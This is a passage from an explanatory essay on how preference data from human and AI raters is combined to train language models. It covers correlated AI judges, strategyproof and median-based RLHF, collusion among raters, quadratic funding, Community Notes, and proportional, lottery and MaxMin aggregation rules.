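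The weight of groups like these depends on how many comparisons a company collects under each instruction. If it collects twice as many under the first, it doubles that side's weight without anyone changing their mind. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by giving raters no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Raters with the same employer could also form a group, through shared training or a wish to please the same supervisor, but none of these studies compares raters from different employers.

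### How many votes is a panel of AI judges worth?

Developers often use AI models as raters, and sometimes combine several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine are older than today's leading models.

In three of the tests, the models answered questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with most of them. In the fourth test, the models chose the better of two AI answers. Each test had 1,000 items. The effective number of votes comes from the same formula as for human voters, with r as the average correlation between two judges' errors:

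| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likely explanations | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

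With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The predictions in the last column already account for how hard each question is, so differences in difficulty alone don't explain the correlation.

Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. On the first set, they were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9 percent of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

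Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, since the majority of a hundred people isn't always right about an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items would be worth between four and six independent votes. Kohli draws labels at random from the pool for each item, treating people as interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

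Using models from different companies hardly helped in Kohli's study. Two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, perhaps partly because some of its 21 judges differ only in their prompts. Those 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, close to Kohli's result, although this panel did outperform each of its members.

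Many developers use a single judge for a whole dataset. Having it label more prompts gives the reward model more examples but doesn't reduce the judge's bias. The reward model could average out many of the judge's errors if they were random, but it learns the errors that the judge makes consistently. In Kohli's first test, about half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong came from marking a contradiction where most people saw none.

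AI judges are therefore the clearest measured case of raters whose votes are correlated. Nobody instructed the nine models to agree, so they are a bloc through common influence. Human raters could join the same bloc if they used chatbots to do their work, which Kirk and colleagues took care to discourage in their survey.

### Can one rater mislead the model?

The raters described so far report what they think or what their instructions require. But a rater who cares about the finished model might get one closer to their own preferences by lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each rater values an answer by adding up its features, such as clarity and humour, weighted by how much that rater cares about each one. The developers choose the comparisons in advance, and a dishonest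 rater labels them using weights other than their own.

One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Here the features have names to make it easier to follow:

| | Clarity | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer Y | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater cares only about clarity and the other only about humour. Answer X is worth 0.5 to each of them, while answer Y is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, a method that maximises total value picks X, which has a total of 1 compared with 0.75 for Y. But if the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, humour appears to have no net value and the method picks Y. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

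Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group, however many honest raters there are. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The researchers proved that without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of raters. By a classic theorem about voting, such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater out of a hundred, that rater may be the only one who likes the result.

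### Using the median instead of the average

To get around this, they assume that a model can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes those choices most probable.)
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
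3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters instead of the average.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that are still plausible.

The median resists exaggeration. Suppose five raters give humour weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median is 2. If the person at 0 reports −100 instead, the average falls from 2 to −18, but the median stays at 2. That person could move the median only by reporting a number above 2, which would raise it further from the 0 they want. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that averages are still the usual choice when people submit numbers, partly because they are easier to explain to the public than some median rules.

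The protection against lying isn't perfect, because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guaranteed quality of the result is harder to maintain, because one part of the possible shortfall grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. If k doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. PRISM participants rated answers to only about 18 messages each.

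Even when everyone is honest, the median can also ignore a minority's strong preference. If four raters give a feature a weight of 0 and the fifth gives it 10, the median is 0 and the fifth rater's preference has no effect. This could easily happen to the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. The researchers' guarantee assumes that the median will be close to the average when there are many raters, which is doubtful when a small group cares intensely. Their results are all proofs, and they didn't test the method on a language model.

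### Does pooled training reward honesty?

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who also assume that people value answers by adding up features, reached a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary pooled training. They proved that if the training prompts resemble the ones people later use, a pooled model has the same average effect on each person as picking a random rater for every prompt and following that rater's choice. Lying can't help you in such a lottery, because your ratings matter only when it picks you, and then you want your real favourite.

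This requires raters to choose the answer they prefer every time. Real choices are less consistent, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers plain answers might naturally choose them 60 percent of the time, but would gain influence by choosing them every time.

The result is compatible with the finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Borda rule gives raters a reason to misreport, because the two concern different uses of the ratings. In the lottery, a small change in the ratings makes a small change in how often the model gives an answer. Raters have more reason to misreport when training makes the model almost always give an answer that is only slightly ahead in the ratings.

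### Can a group do what one rater can't?

These guarantees consider one dishonest rater at a time. Groups can sometimes gain when no individual can, even under the median. Suppose three raters care about whether a chatbot tells jokes and uses bullet points. A positive number means that the rater wants the feature, and its size shows how much:

| Rater | Jokes | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −2 |
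| Ben | −2 | +3 |
| Carla | −2 | −2 |

Both medians are −2, so the chatbot avoids jokes and bullet points. If each person gains the size of the number shown when they get their way and loses it when they don't, Ana and Ben each lose 3 and gain 2, for a total of −1, while Carla's total is 4.

Neither Ana nor Ben can improve on this alone. But suppose they agree to rate as if they both liked jokes and bullet points. The median rating for each becomes positive, so the chatbot uses both. Ana and Ben now get +1 each, while Carla gets −4, and the total for all three falls from +2 to −2. This is the same kind of deal as the one over the night market and the dogs. It would also work if the chatbot followed a randomly chosen rater.

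Ana and Ben had to find each other, know what each other wanted and trust each other to keep the deal. Paid strangers who rate answers alone could hardly do this. Users, who also supply some training data, could do so more easily because they have more at stake in how a chatbot behaves and can organise in public.

Other researchers have studied groups more directly, though not groups of people with preferences about AI answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work on training methods that can withstand an adversary who alters some fraction of the data. That fraction could come from an organised group, but this work doesn't cover the group's aims or whether its members would stick together. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two coordinated groups supply altered résumés to a program that predicts jobs. Each group plants a signal in its résumés and changes their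 labels so that the program later assigns any résumé with that signal to the group's chosen job. Because members control both the text and the labels, they have more power than raters who only choose between answers a developer has supplied.

None of these studies documents an organised bloc of raters that changed a real chatbot. They are proofs, simulations and controlled experiments, so they would be unlikely to uncover one. An and Du list strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. A developer would have difficulty detecting such a bloc, because raters who have made a pact can produce the same labels as raters who honestly agree. Scholars of party discipline in Congress face the same difficulty.

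## Can a rule give less weight to votes that move together?

Suppose a hundred people vote on whether a bridge is safe, and sixty say yes. The sixty may have inspected the bridge separately, or they may all have followed one engineer. The ballots are the same either way, so an anonymous rule that uses only this vote must give the same result in both cases.

*Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) describes an extreme case in which one voter is at the centre of a network and everyone else is linked only to her. All the voters form a first impression. The central voter then weighs everyone's impressions, while the others replace theirs with her first impression. With 101 voters, each of whose first impressions is right 60 percent of the time, the central voter's ballot is right about 98 percent of the time if she sides with the majority of impressions. The other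 hundred ballots are identical and right only 60 percent of the time. When she disagrees with them, any reasonable anonymous rule follows the hundred, although someone who knew the network would follow her.

To discount some votes, a rule needs more information, such as how the same people voted on other questions, who influences whom, or which groups people belong to. A rule that uses voting records can still be anonymous in the broader sense that the result stays the same if two people trade their entire records.

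### Weighting correlated judgments

If votes are judgments, statistics suggests how large the discount should be. Suppose the sixty who said yes all trained at the same firm, and the correlation r between any two of their votes is 0.1. The other forty are independent of them and of one another. The effective number of votes among the sixty is then only about 8.7. The most precise way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, so the sixty should get a total weight of 8.7 and the forty a weight of 40. No then wins easily. (This assumes that everyone is equally competent. Otherwise the weights should also reflect each person's log-odds of being right.)

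Estimating r is difficult. If two voters are each right 55 percent of the time, you would need their votes on about 400 questions to clearly distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from chance. To separate shared error from shared skill, you would also need to know the right answers.

Correlation can also make a vote for an option count against it. Suppose Ana's vote reflects both real knowledge and a rumour, while Ben's reflects only the rumour. If both vote yes, the rumour may explain Ana's vote, so her yes would have been stronger evidence if Ben had voted no. Pivato cites a 1984 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman showing that, with some patterns of correlation, a rule that counts some yes votes against an option can be more reliable than majority voting.

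Another approach is to look for rules that stay accurate without giving any votes less weight. In Procaccia and colleagues' main model, each link in a network is a conversation that gives both people the same rough estimate of how good each option is. Voters average the estimates they hear and rank the options accordingly. In a large electorate, the Copeland rule and others that follow head-to-head majorities almost certainly find the correct ranking, whatever the network looks like, as long as nobody relies too heavily on one conversation. This is because voters with few links share information with few people, and voters with many links have heard enough that they are probably right.

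The Borda rule, which ordinary reward-model fitting resembles, also works if every estimate is equally noisy, but it is less dependable because it can fail if some options are harder to judge than others. All these guarantees assume that conversations are independent. That is doubtful, since two people who talk to the same friend will probably both hear the friend's opinions. The case of the central voter shows how badly a vote can go wrong without independence.

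### Discounts for people who give together

A second family of rules comes from methods for funding public goods. *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl) proposed quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with one $100 donation gets $100, while a project with a hundred $1 donations gets $10,000, with a central fund paying the difference. Quadratic voting, a related method, gives each person a budget of credits and deducts n² credits for n votes, so people can show how much they care without easily dominating the result.

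Multiplying out the square shows that the fund pays a subsidy of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors, where cᵢ and cⱼ are the amounts they give. This makes the method easy to exploit. Two conspirators who each give $1,000 to a sham project earn $2,000 from the fund, and they can earn more by giving more.

In a forum post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin proposed reducing each pair's subsidy according to how much they give to the same projects. The post multiplies the subsidy by

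M / (M + T)

where T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all projects and M is a number the organisers choose. Suppose M is $10. If two people each give $90 to the same project, their subsidy falls from $180 to $18. However much they give, it never reaches $20. A group of k conspirators can never get more than k(k − 1)M.

One reader objected that this would penalise people who independently care about the same thing, such as climate change. Buterin accepted that the method discriminates against strong shared preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways to cooperate. Another reader said that whether to give correlated votes less weight depends on "whether you are using voters as pain sensors or as decision makers". If a thousand people report the same pain, there is a lot of pain, even if their reports are perfectly correlated.

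Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that Buterin's discount didn't meet their definition of resistance to collusion, and proposed methods that use people's social groups instead. Their reasoning also applies to honest donors. Quadratic funding subsidises a gift because a selfish donor would ignore its benefit to others. Friends already take some of the benefit to each other into account, so the full subsidy is too large for their gifts.

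Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used a method of this kind since late 2023. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, explain how it works:

1. Take two groups, and set aside anyone who belongs to both.
2. Add up what the remaining members of each group gave to the project, giving less weight to people who belong to many groups.
3. Multiply the two totals and take the square root.
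4. Repeat for every pair of groups and add up the results.

Suppose there are two separate groups. Project A gets $1 each from a hundred members of the first group, and Project B gets $1 each from twenty people, ten from each group. Ordinary quadratic funding gives A about 26 times as much subsidy as B. The new method gives the whole subsidy to B, because nobody in the second group supported A.

Such a rule depends on how the organisers define the groups. Gitcoin first looked at public records of the events donors had attended and the organisations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had such records. It then tried grouping donors who supported exactly the same set of projects, but conspirators could avoid being grouped by each adding a small donation to a different project. Finally, it treated each project's donors as a group.

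This last choice brings back the problem of identical ballots. Two people who support exactly the same projects belong to the same groups, so they are never on opposite sides of a comparison and earn no subsidy as a pair, whether they conspired or decided separately. One of the eight volunteer organisers Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that this had happened.

An earlier version guaranteed mathematically that large groups could not take too much of the fund. But donors' groups overlapped so much that the rule discounted every donation, and projects ended up with nearly equal funding. The version Gitcoin kept has no such guarantee. All eight organisers interviewed thought it distributed money better than ordinary quadratic funding, and 32 of 38 funding rounds used it at least in part. Half the organisers worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The interviews are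 encouraging, but they covered only eight organisers, and the method's designers conducted them.

The same approach could apply to quadratic voting, and *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests using it for decisions about AI alignment. If a hundred voters in one group each spend one credit, they get √100, or 10, votes between them. That is close to the right weight for a bloc whose members disagree but all vote with its majority, and far too little for a hundred people who really want the same thing.

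### Rewarding agreement across groups

A third kind of rule looks for options that have support in every group. Suppose 70 percent of people belong to one group and 30 percent to another:

| Statement | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Average over everyone | Two groups' support multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

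Averaging favours X, and multiplying favours Y. On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people with similar voting records, estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplies these chances. Polis's developers call the result group-informed consensus.

The result depends on the number of groups but not on their sizes. X would still score 0.18 if the smaller group contained only 1 percent of the people, so a tiny group can make a popular statement lose. If the software split the larger group into three, each with the same opinions as before, X would win without anyone changing their vote, because X would score 0.9³ × 0.2, or 0.146, and Y would score 0.6⁴, or 0.130.

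When people are making judgments, agreement across groups can be stronger evidence than the size of any one group. Suppose two groups each follow their own newspaper, and each newspaper is independently right 70 percent of the time. The groups agree on the right answer 49 percent of the time and on the wrong one 9 percent of the time, so when they agree they are right about 84 percent of the time. The larger group alone is right only 70 percent of the time, however many members it has. But the groups disagree on the other 42 percent of questions, and a rule that requires agreement gives no answer to those.

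### Community Notes

The best-known rule of this kind decides which corrections appear under posts on X. Volunteers write notes, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system, which X first called Birdwatch, shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula:

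predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general average and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that the model learns viewpoints from the ratings alone, without labels such as liberal or conservative.

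The program searches for numbers that fit the ratings closely and penalizes large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on iₙ as on fₙ. If a shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model therefore tends to attribute that support to the viewpoint instead of the note. A note appears publicly only if its iₙ is at least 0.40, its fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

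Suppose X and Y are two notes, the larger camp is at +1 on the scale and the smaller at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone. If we ignore the penalties, the equations for X are 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.2, so its iₙ is 0.25 and its fₙ is 0.35. For Y, iₙ is 0.30 and fₙ is 0. Y scores higher, but neither note would appear publicly.

In this simple case, iₙ is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3. As in Polis, camp sizes don't matter, but the two rules can still disagree. If the smaller camp's support for X rose from 20 to 35 percent, X would beat Y in the rating model but still lose under multiplication.

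The penalties also make it hard for a note with few ratings to appear. Laprevotte calculates that they work like about nine extra ratings that give the note no credit. A note that would score 0.5 without the penalties needs 36 real ratings to reach 0.40. Another "helpful" rating can lower a note's score if it comes from someone who shares the note's viewpoint, much as Ben's yes weakened Ana's.

Good evidence indicates that the notes people see are useful. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent, and one in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But X shows only about 9 percent of its notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted a similar system, publishes 6 percent and considers its system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

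Some of this delay could be avoided without giving up cross-group agreement. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. When applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have added 35,945 that raters judged about as good as the ones only X's system chose. Under this rule, a supportive rating can never count against a note.

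### What happens to true but divisive statements?

A correct note will not be published if one camp refuses to accept it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 27 percent of notes about scams, but only about 7 percent of those about elections or immigration and 6 percent of those about Israel and Gaza. The system publishes the smallest share of notes on the subjects where people disagree most. These figures don't show how many good notes it rejects, because some of the unpublished notes were probably bad.

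The single scale of viewpoints is also too simple. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, a second scale clearly improved its predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while a third added little. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 72 percent of those nearest the middle of the second scale and 12 percent of those furthest from it.

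Adding the second scale wouldn't by itself get these notes approved, because they score low on helpfulness with either model. The ratings can't determine what should count as agreement, so the designers would have to decide whether to require it across both divides, which would block more notes, or across either one, which would let more through.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated raters can disguise themselves by imitating agreement between opposing camps. X has since deployed countermeasures. Stopping a note is easier, because a bloc only has to withhold one camp's support. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

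### Asking the public about AI

AI developers have tried cross-group rules too. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI model should behave. They turned the statements with enough support across two opinion groups into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The new model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The tests compared two constitutions, so they don't show that multiplying the groups' support worked better than averaging it would have.

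The constitution left out a statement that AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and another that it should do the reverse, because the two groups disagreed about them. A social media site can simply not show a note, but a chatbot still has to answer when someone asks about liberty and the common good. If the public's rules don't cover the question, the developer's other choices will determine what the chatbot says.

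OpenAI has since used a more ordinary survey. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't.

AI agents could also deliberate on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 people. Participants preferred having their own agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents could reliably move a policy towards what their user wanted, and had more influence when told to be wordier or less cooperative. A group that shared good instructions could therefore gain influence without adding any members. If all the agents ran on the same AI model, they might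 also make the same mistakes, even if their users had nothing in common.

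## Can each group get a share of the outcome instead?

Another approach is to let blocs form but limit each one's share of the outcome. A group with 30 percent of the voters gets roughly 30 percent of the decisions, whether its members think for themselves or copy one another. This approach doesn't require knowing why people vote alike, but it only works if the outcome can be divided.

### Choosing four films

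Suppose the 100 members of a film club are choosing four films. Each member approves as many films as they like, and the four with the most approvals win. If 51 members approve the same four comedies, 30 the same four thrillers and 19 the same four documentaries, the four comedies win.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard that rules this out. When n people choose k items, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same item must include someone who approves a winner. Here n/k is 25, so the standard protects the 30 thriller fans but not the 19 documentary fans.

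A simple procedure always meets this standard. It picks the film with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain. Suppose 25 people all approve the same film, but none of them approves any of the four films picked. Their film would have had at least 25 supporters at every step, so each film picked must have had at least 25 too. The four picks would then have set aside all 100 members, including those 25, which contradicts the assumption.

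The standard is weak, because it would allow one comedy, one thriller and two documentaries. In Aziz and colleagues' stronger version, if a group is ℓ times as large and its members all approve the same ℓ items, at least one member must approve at least ℓ of the winners. This entitles the 51 comedy fans to two comedies.

Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, meets the stronger version. Each person gives a set of films 1 point for the first film in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the set with the most points wins. The first comedy adds 51 points, the second 25.5 and the third 17. The first thriller adds 30 and the first documentary 19, so the club watches two comedies, one thriller and one documentary.

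### A hundred questions

Suppose an AI model faces 100 questions, and 100 raters split into the same groups of 51 and 49 on every one. Majority choice gives the larger group its preferred answer every time, so the smaller group never gets its way. Proportional approval voting gives the larger group its preferred answer on 51 questions and the smaller group its preferred answer on the other 49.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, studied several rules for repeated decisions like these. One, based on the work of Edvard Phragmén, doesn't require knowing the later questions. Each decision adds a load of 1, which the supporters of the winning option share, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load among its supporters as low as possible. A first win would give each of the 51 a load of 1/51, or each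 of the 49 a load of 1/49, so the 51 win first. A second win would raise their loads to 2/51, which is more than 1/49, so the 49 win next. The two groups take turns almost throughout and finish with 51 wins to 49.

The guarantee covers any set of people who agree, so nobody has to define the groups beforehand. If they agree on only some of the questions, the guarantee shrinks in proportion. Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on a large survey of moral dilemmas. They trained a model on each country's answers and used the models' predictions as votes. When the countries didn't already agree, the rules spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers.

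Taking turns suits a committee better than a chatbot, because a user who asks only question 17 gains nothing from her group's win on question 18. Taking turns also treats every question as equally important, so the 49 could win 49 trivial questions and lose the ones they care about. Which questions each group wins also depends on the order in which they are asked.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

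A model could instead choose its answers at random, but not every lottery protects the 49. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. When the three councillors' preferences for the park, the library and the road form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a lottery of this kind. The language model learns to produce answers that are preferred to those from versions of itself. A second model, which predicts which of two answers raters would prefer, makes these comparisons and replaces the reward model that gives each answer a single score. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies can.

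They also point out that a strict Condorcet winner gets all the probability. Suppose a lottery gives the 51 raters' answer 90 percent of the time and the other answer 10 percent of the time. The other answer loses to the majority's by two percentage points, so always giving the majority's answer beats this lottery by 0.2 points on average. Only a lottery that always gives the majority's answer is unbeaten, so the result over 100 questions is again 100 to 0.

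Nash learning therefore handles cycles but doesn't restrain a majority bloc. Its strong guarantee about average welfare doesn't cover how evenly that welfare is spread. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the result less extreme, but it doesn't favour the 49 in particular.

### Following a random rater

The most direct way to give each group its share is to pick a rater at random for each question and use that rater's favourite answer. Theorists call this a random dictatorship. Over the 100 questions the 51 get their way about 51 times, give or take five. (If one draw settled all 100 questions, somebody would get everything.)

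Such a lottery gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Allan Gibbard. Roughly, if people's preferences can take any form, these lotteries are the only rules that give nobody a reason to lie and always follow a unanimous choice. But if people value an answer by adding up the values of its features, other rules also meet both conditions, including a separate majority vote on each question. So resistance to lying alone doesn't justify a lottery over majority choice. That resistance also applies only to individuals, since two raters can still gain by trading favours, as Ana and Ben did over jokes and bullet points.

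Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model whose answers vary at random can match the lottery's average effect on every person, either exactly or as closely as you like, so a company wouldn't need to hold an actual draw.

The lottery does badly when there is a good compromise. Suppose each group values its favourite answer at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0, and everyone values a third answer at 0.9. The lottery never picks the third answer, because it is nobody's favourite, so people get about 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare a random dictatorship can lose in the worst case. This case arises when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In the four sets of real preferences they examined, the loss was limited.

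A lottery can also pick an answer that nearly everyone rejects. If 3 percent of raters want a chatbot to insult its users, it will insult them 3 percent of the time. If the question has a correct answer, the lottery is only as accurate as an average rater, so asking many people doesn't improve accuracy.

### Estimating shares from comparisons

Raters' pairwise comparisons may not reveal their favourites. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of a third of raters in the second, so no method that uses only the pooled comparisons can reproduce the random-rater lottery in both.

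Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, looked for a method that comes close. Besides two standard conditions, they wanted it to satisfy two new ones:

- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least some fraction α of the share of raters who rank it first. If α is 1, every group gets its full share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: however a group misreports its preferences, there is a limit on the probability of its favourite answer. The limit rises with the group's true size and reaches 100 percent only if the group is everyone.

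Their algorithm starts from the fact that people who rank an answer first prefer it in every comparison. An answer's share of first choices therefore can't be larger than its worst head-to-head result, u. The algorithm makes each answer's probability proportional to this upper limit:

p(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

With two answers, the limits are 51 and 49 percent, so the probabilities match the groups exactly. The method also works in the earlier example, where 51 raters ranked the answers A, B, C and 49 ranked them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so C's limit is zero, and A and B again get 51 and 49 percent. But in the population split evenly between A, B, C and C, B, A, every limit is 50 percent, so each answer gets a third. Each group's first choice then gets a third instead of half, and B gets a third although nobody ranks it first.

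No method that relies on pairwise comparisons can avoid such errors. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. With 20 answers, that limit is a tenth. It is even lower for most questions put to a chatbot, which can give far more than 20 answers.

Near-copies of an answer cause another problem. Suppose the 49 raters' favourite comes in two wordings that everyone finds equally good. Each wording gets 49 percent against A and 50 percent against the other, so each has a limit of 49. Together they get 98/149 of the probability, or 66 percent, and A falls to 34 percent. A minority could gain influence this way without any rater lying, because the model had paraphrased its favourite answer.

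The limit on manipulation is also loose. In the worst case, a group with a share w of the raters can raise its favourite's share of the outcome to as much as (w + 1)/2, or 60 percent for a group with 20 percent of the raters. But in a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, groups gained much less by misreporting than under RLHF or Nash learning.

In the film test, the proportional method's recommendations were also less popular overall. Kim and colleagues compared each method's recommendations with films picked at random. People preferred RLHF's choice 78 percent of the time and Nash learning's 77 percent, but both methods had an α of 0, so at least one group got nothing. The proportional method achieved an α of 0.49, but people preferred its choice only 60 percent of the time. Developers can compromise by giving extra weight to answers with high limits, but they can't fully satisfy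 both goals, because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner leaves no probability for anyone else's favourite.

Results for a small language model were less clear. When GPT-4.1 simulated raters who preferred different styles of answer, α rose from 0.38 under a standard training method to 0.50, with almost no loss in win rate. When the simulated raters differed in expertise, α rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

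### Helping the worst-off group

MaxMin methods ignore the size of groups altogether. They train the model to make the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible. If each group values its own answer at 1 and the other group's at 0, this means giving the two answers equally often. That is close to proportional when raters split 51 to 49, but far from it when the minority is small:

| Method | Raters split 51 to 49 | Raters split 95 to 5 |
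|---|---|---|
| Majority choice or maximal lottery | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| Random rater or population-proportional alignment | about 51 to 49 | about 95 to 5 |
| MaxMin | about 50 to 50 | about 50 to 50 |

A group that is hard to please can have even more influence over the outcome. Suppose 99 raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.5, while one rater values A at 0 and B at 0.4. That rater is worse off than the others with either answer, so their preference decides the outcome for all 100, and MaxMin always gives B. Anyone who knew the rule would have a reason to exaggerate their unhappiness.

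The one rater has this power only if the developers treat that rater as a separate group. Chakraborty and colleagues find groups by fitting several reward models at once. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its raters, and repeat. Each step of training then improves the language model for whichever group is currently worst off. Someone still has to choose the number of groups. With too few, a small minority is merged into a larger group, and with too many, a few eccentric raters may gain a veto.

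In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin model beat the starting model 58 percent of the time by the first group's standards and 56 percent by the second's. An ordinary model scored 56 and 45 percent when trained on ten times as many raters from the first group, but 56 and 53 percent when trained on equal numbers, so balancing the raters closed most of the gap. *MPO* (2025) adds that training for several competing goals can be unstable, and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

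A less drastic rule would maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that MaxMin is the special case where this minimum is as high as possible. In their data on AI answers, raising the minimum lowered average welfare, mostly because meeting the demands of a small number of raters made everyone else worse off.

### Keeping several reward models

Developers can keep the disagreement between groups instead of deciding during training how to combine them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 70 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher. For the 100 questions, two reward models with weights of 51 and 49 percent would be enough. The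 method needs only the share of raters who chose each answer, not the raters' identities or any predefined groups.

The set of reward models can be small however many raters there are. If you could copy the tastes of k randomly chosen raters, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error would be no more than ten percentage points. Finding a perfect match is computationally hard, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time, each on the errors the earlier ones leave.

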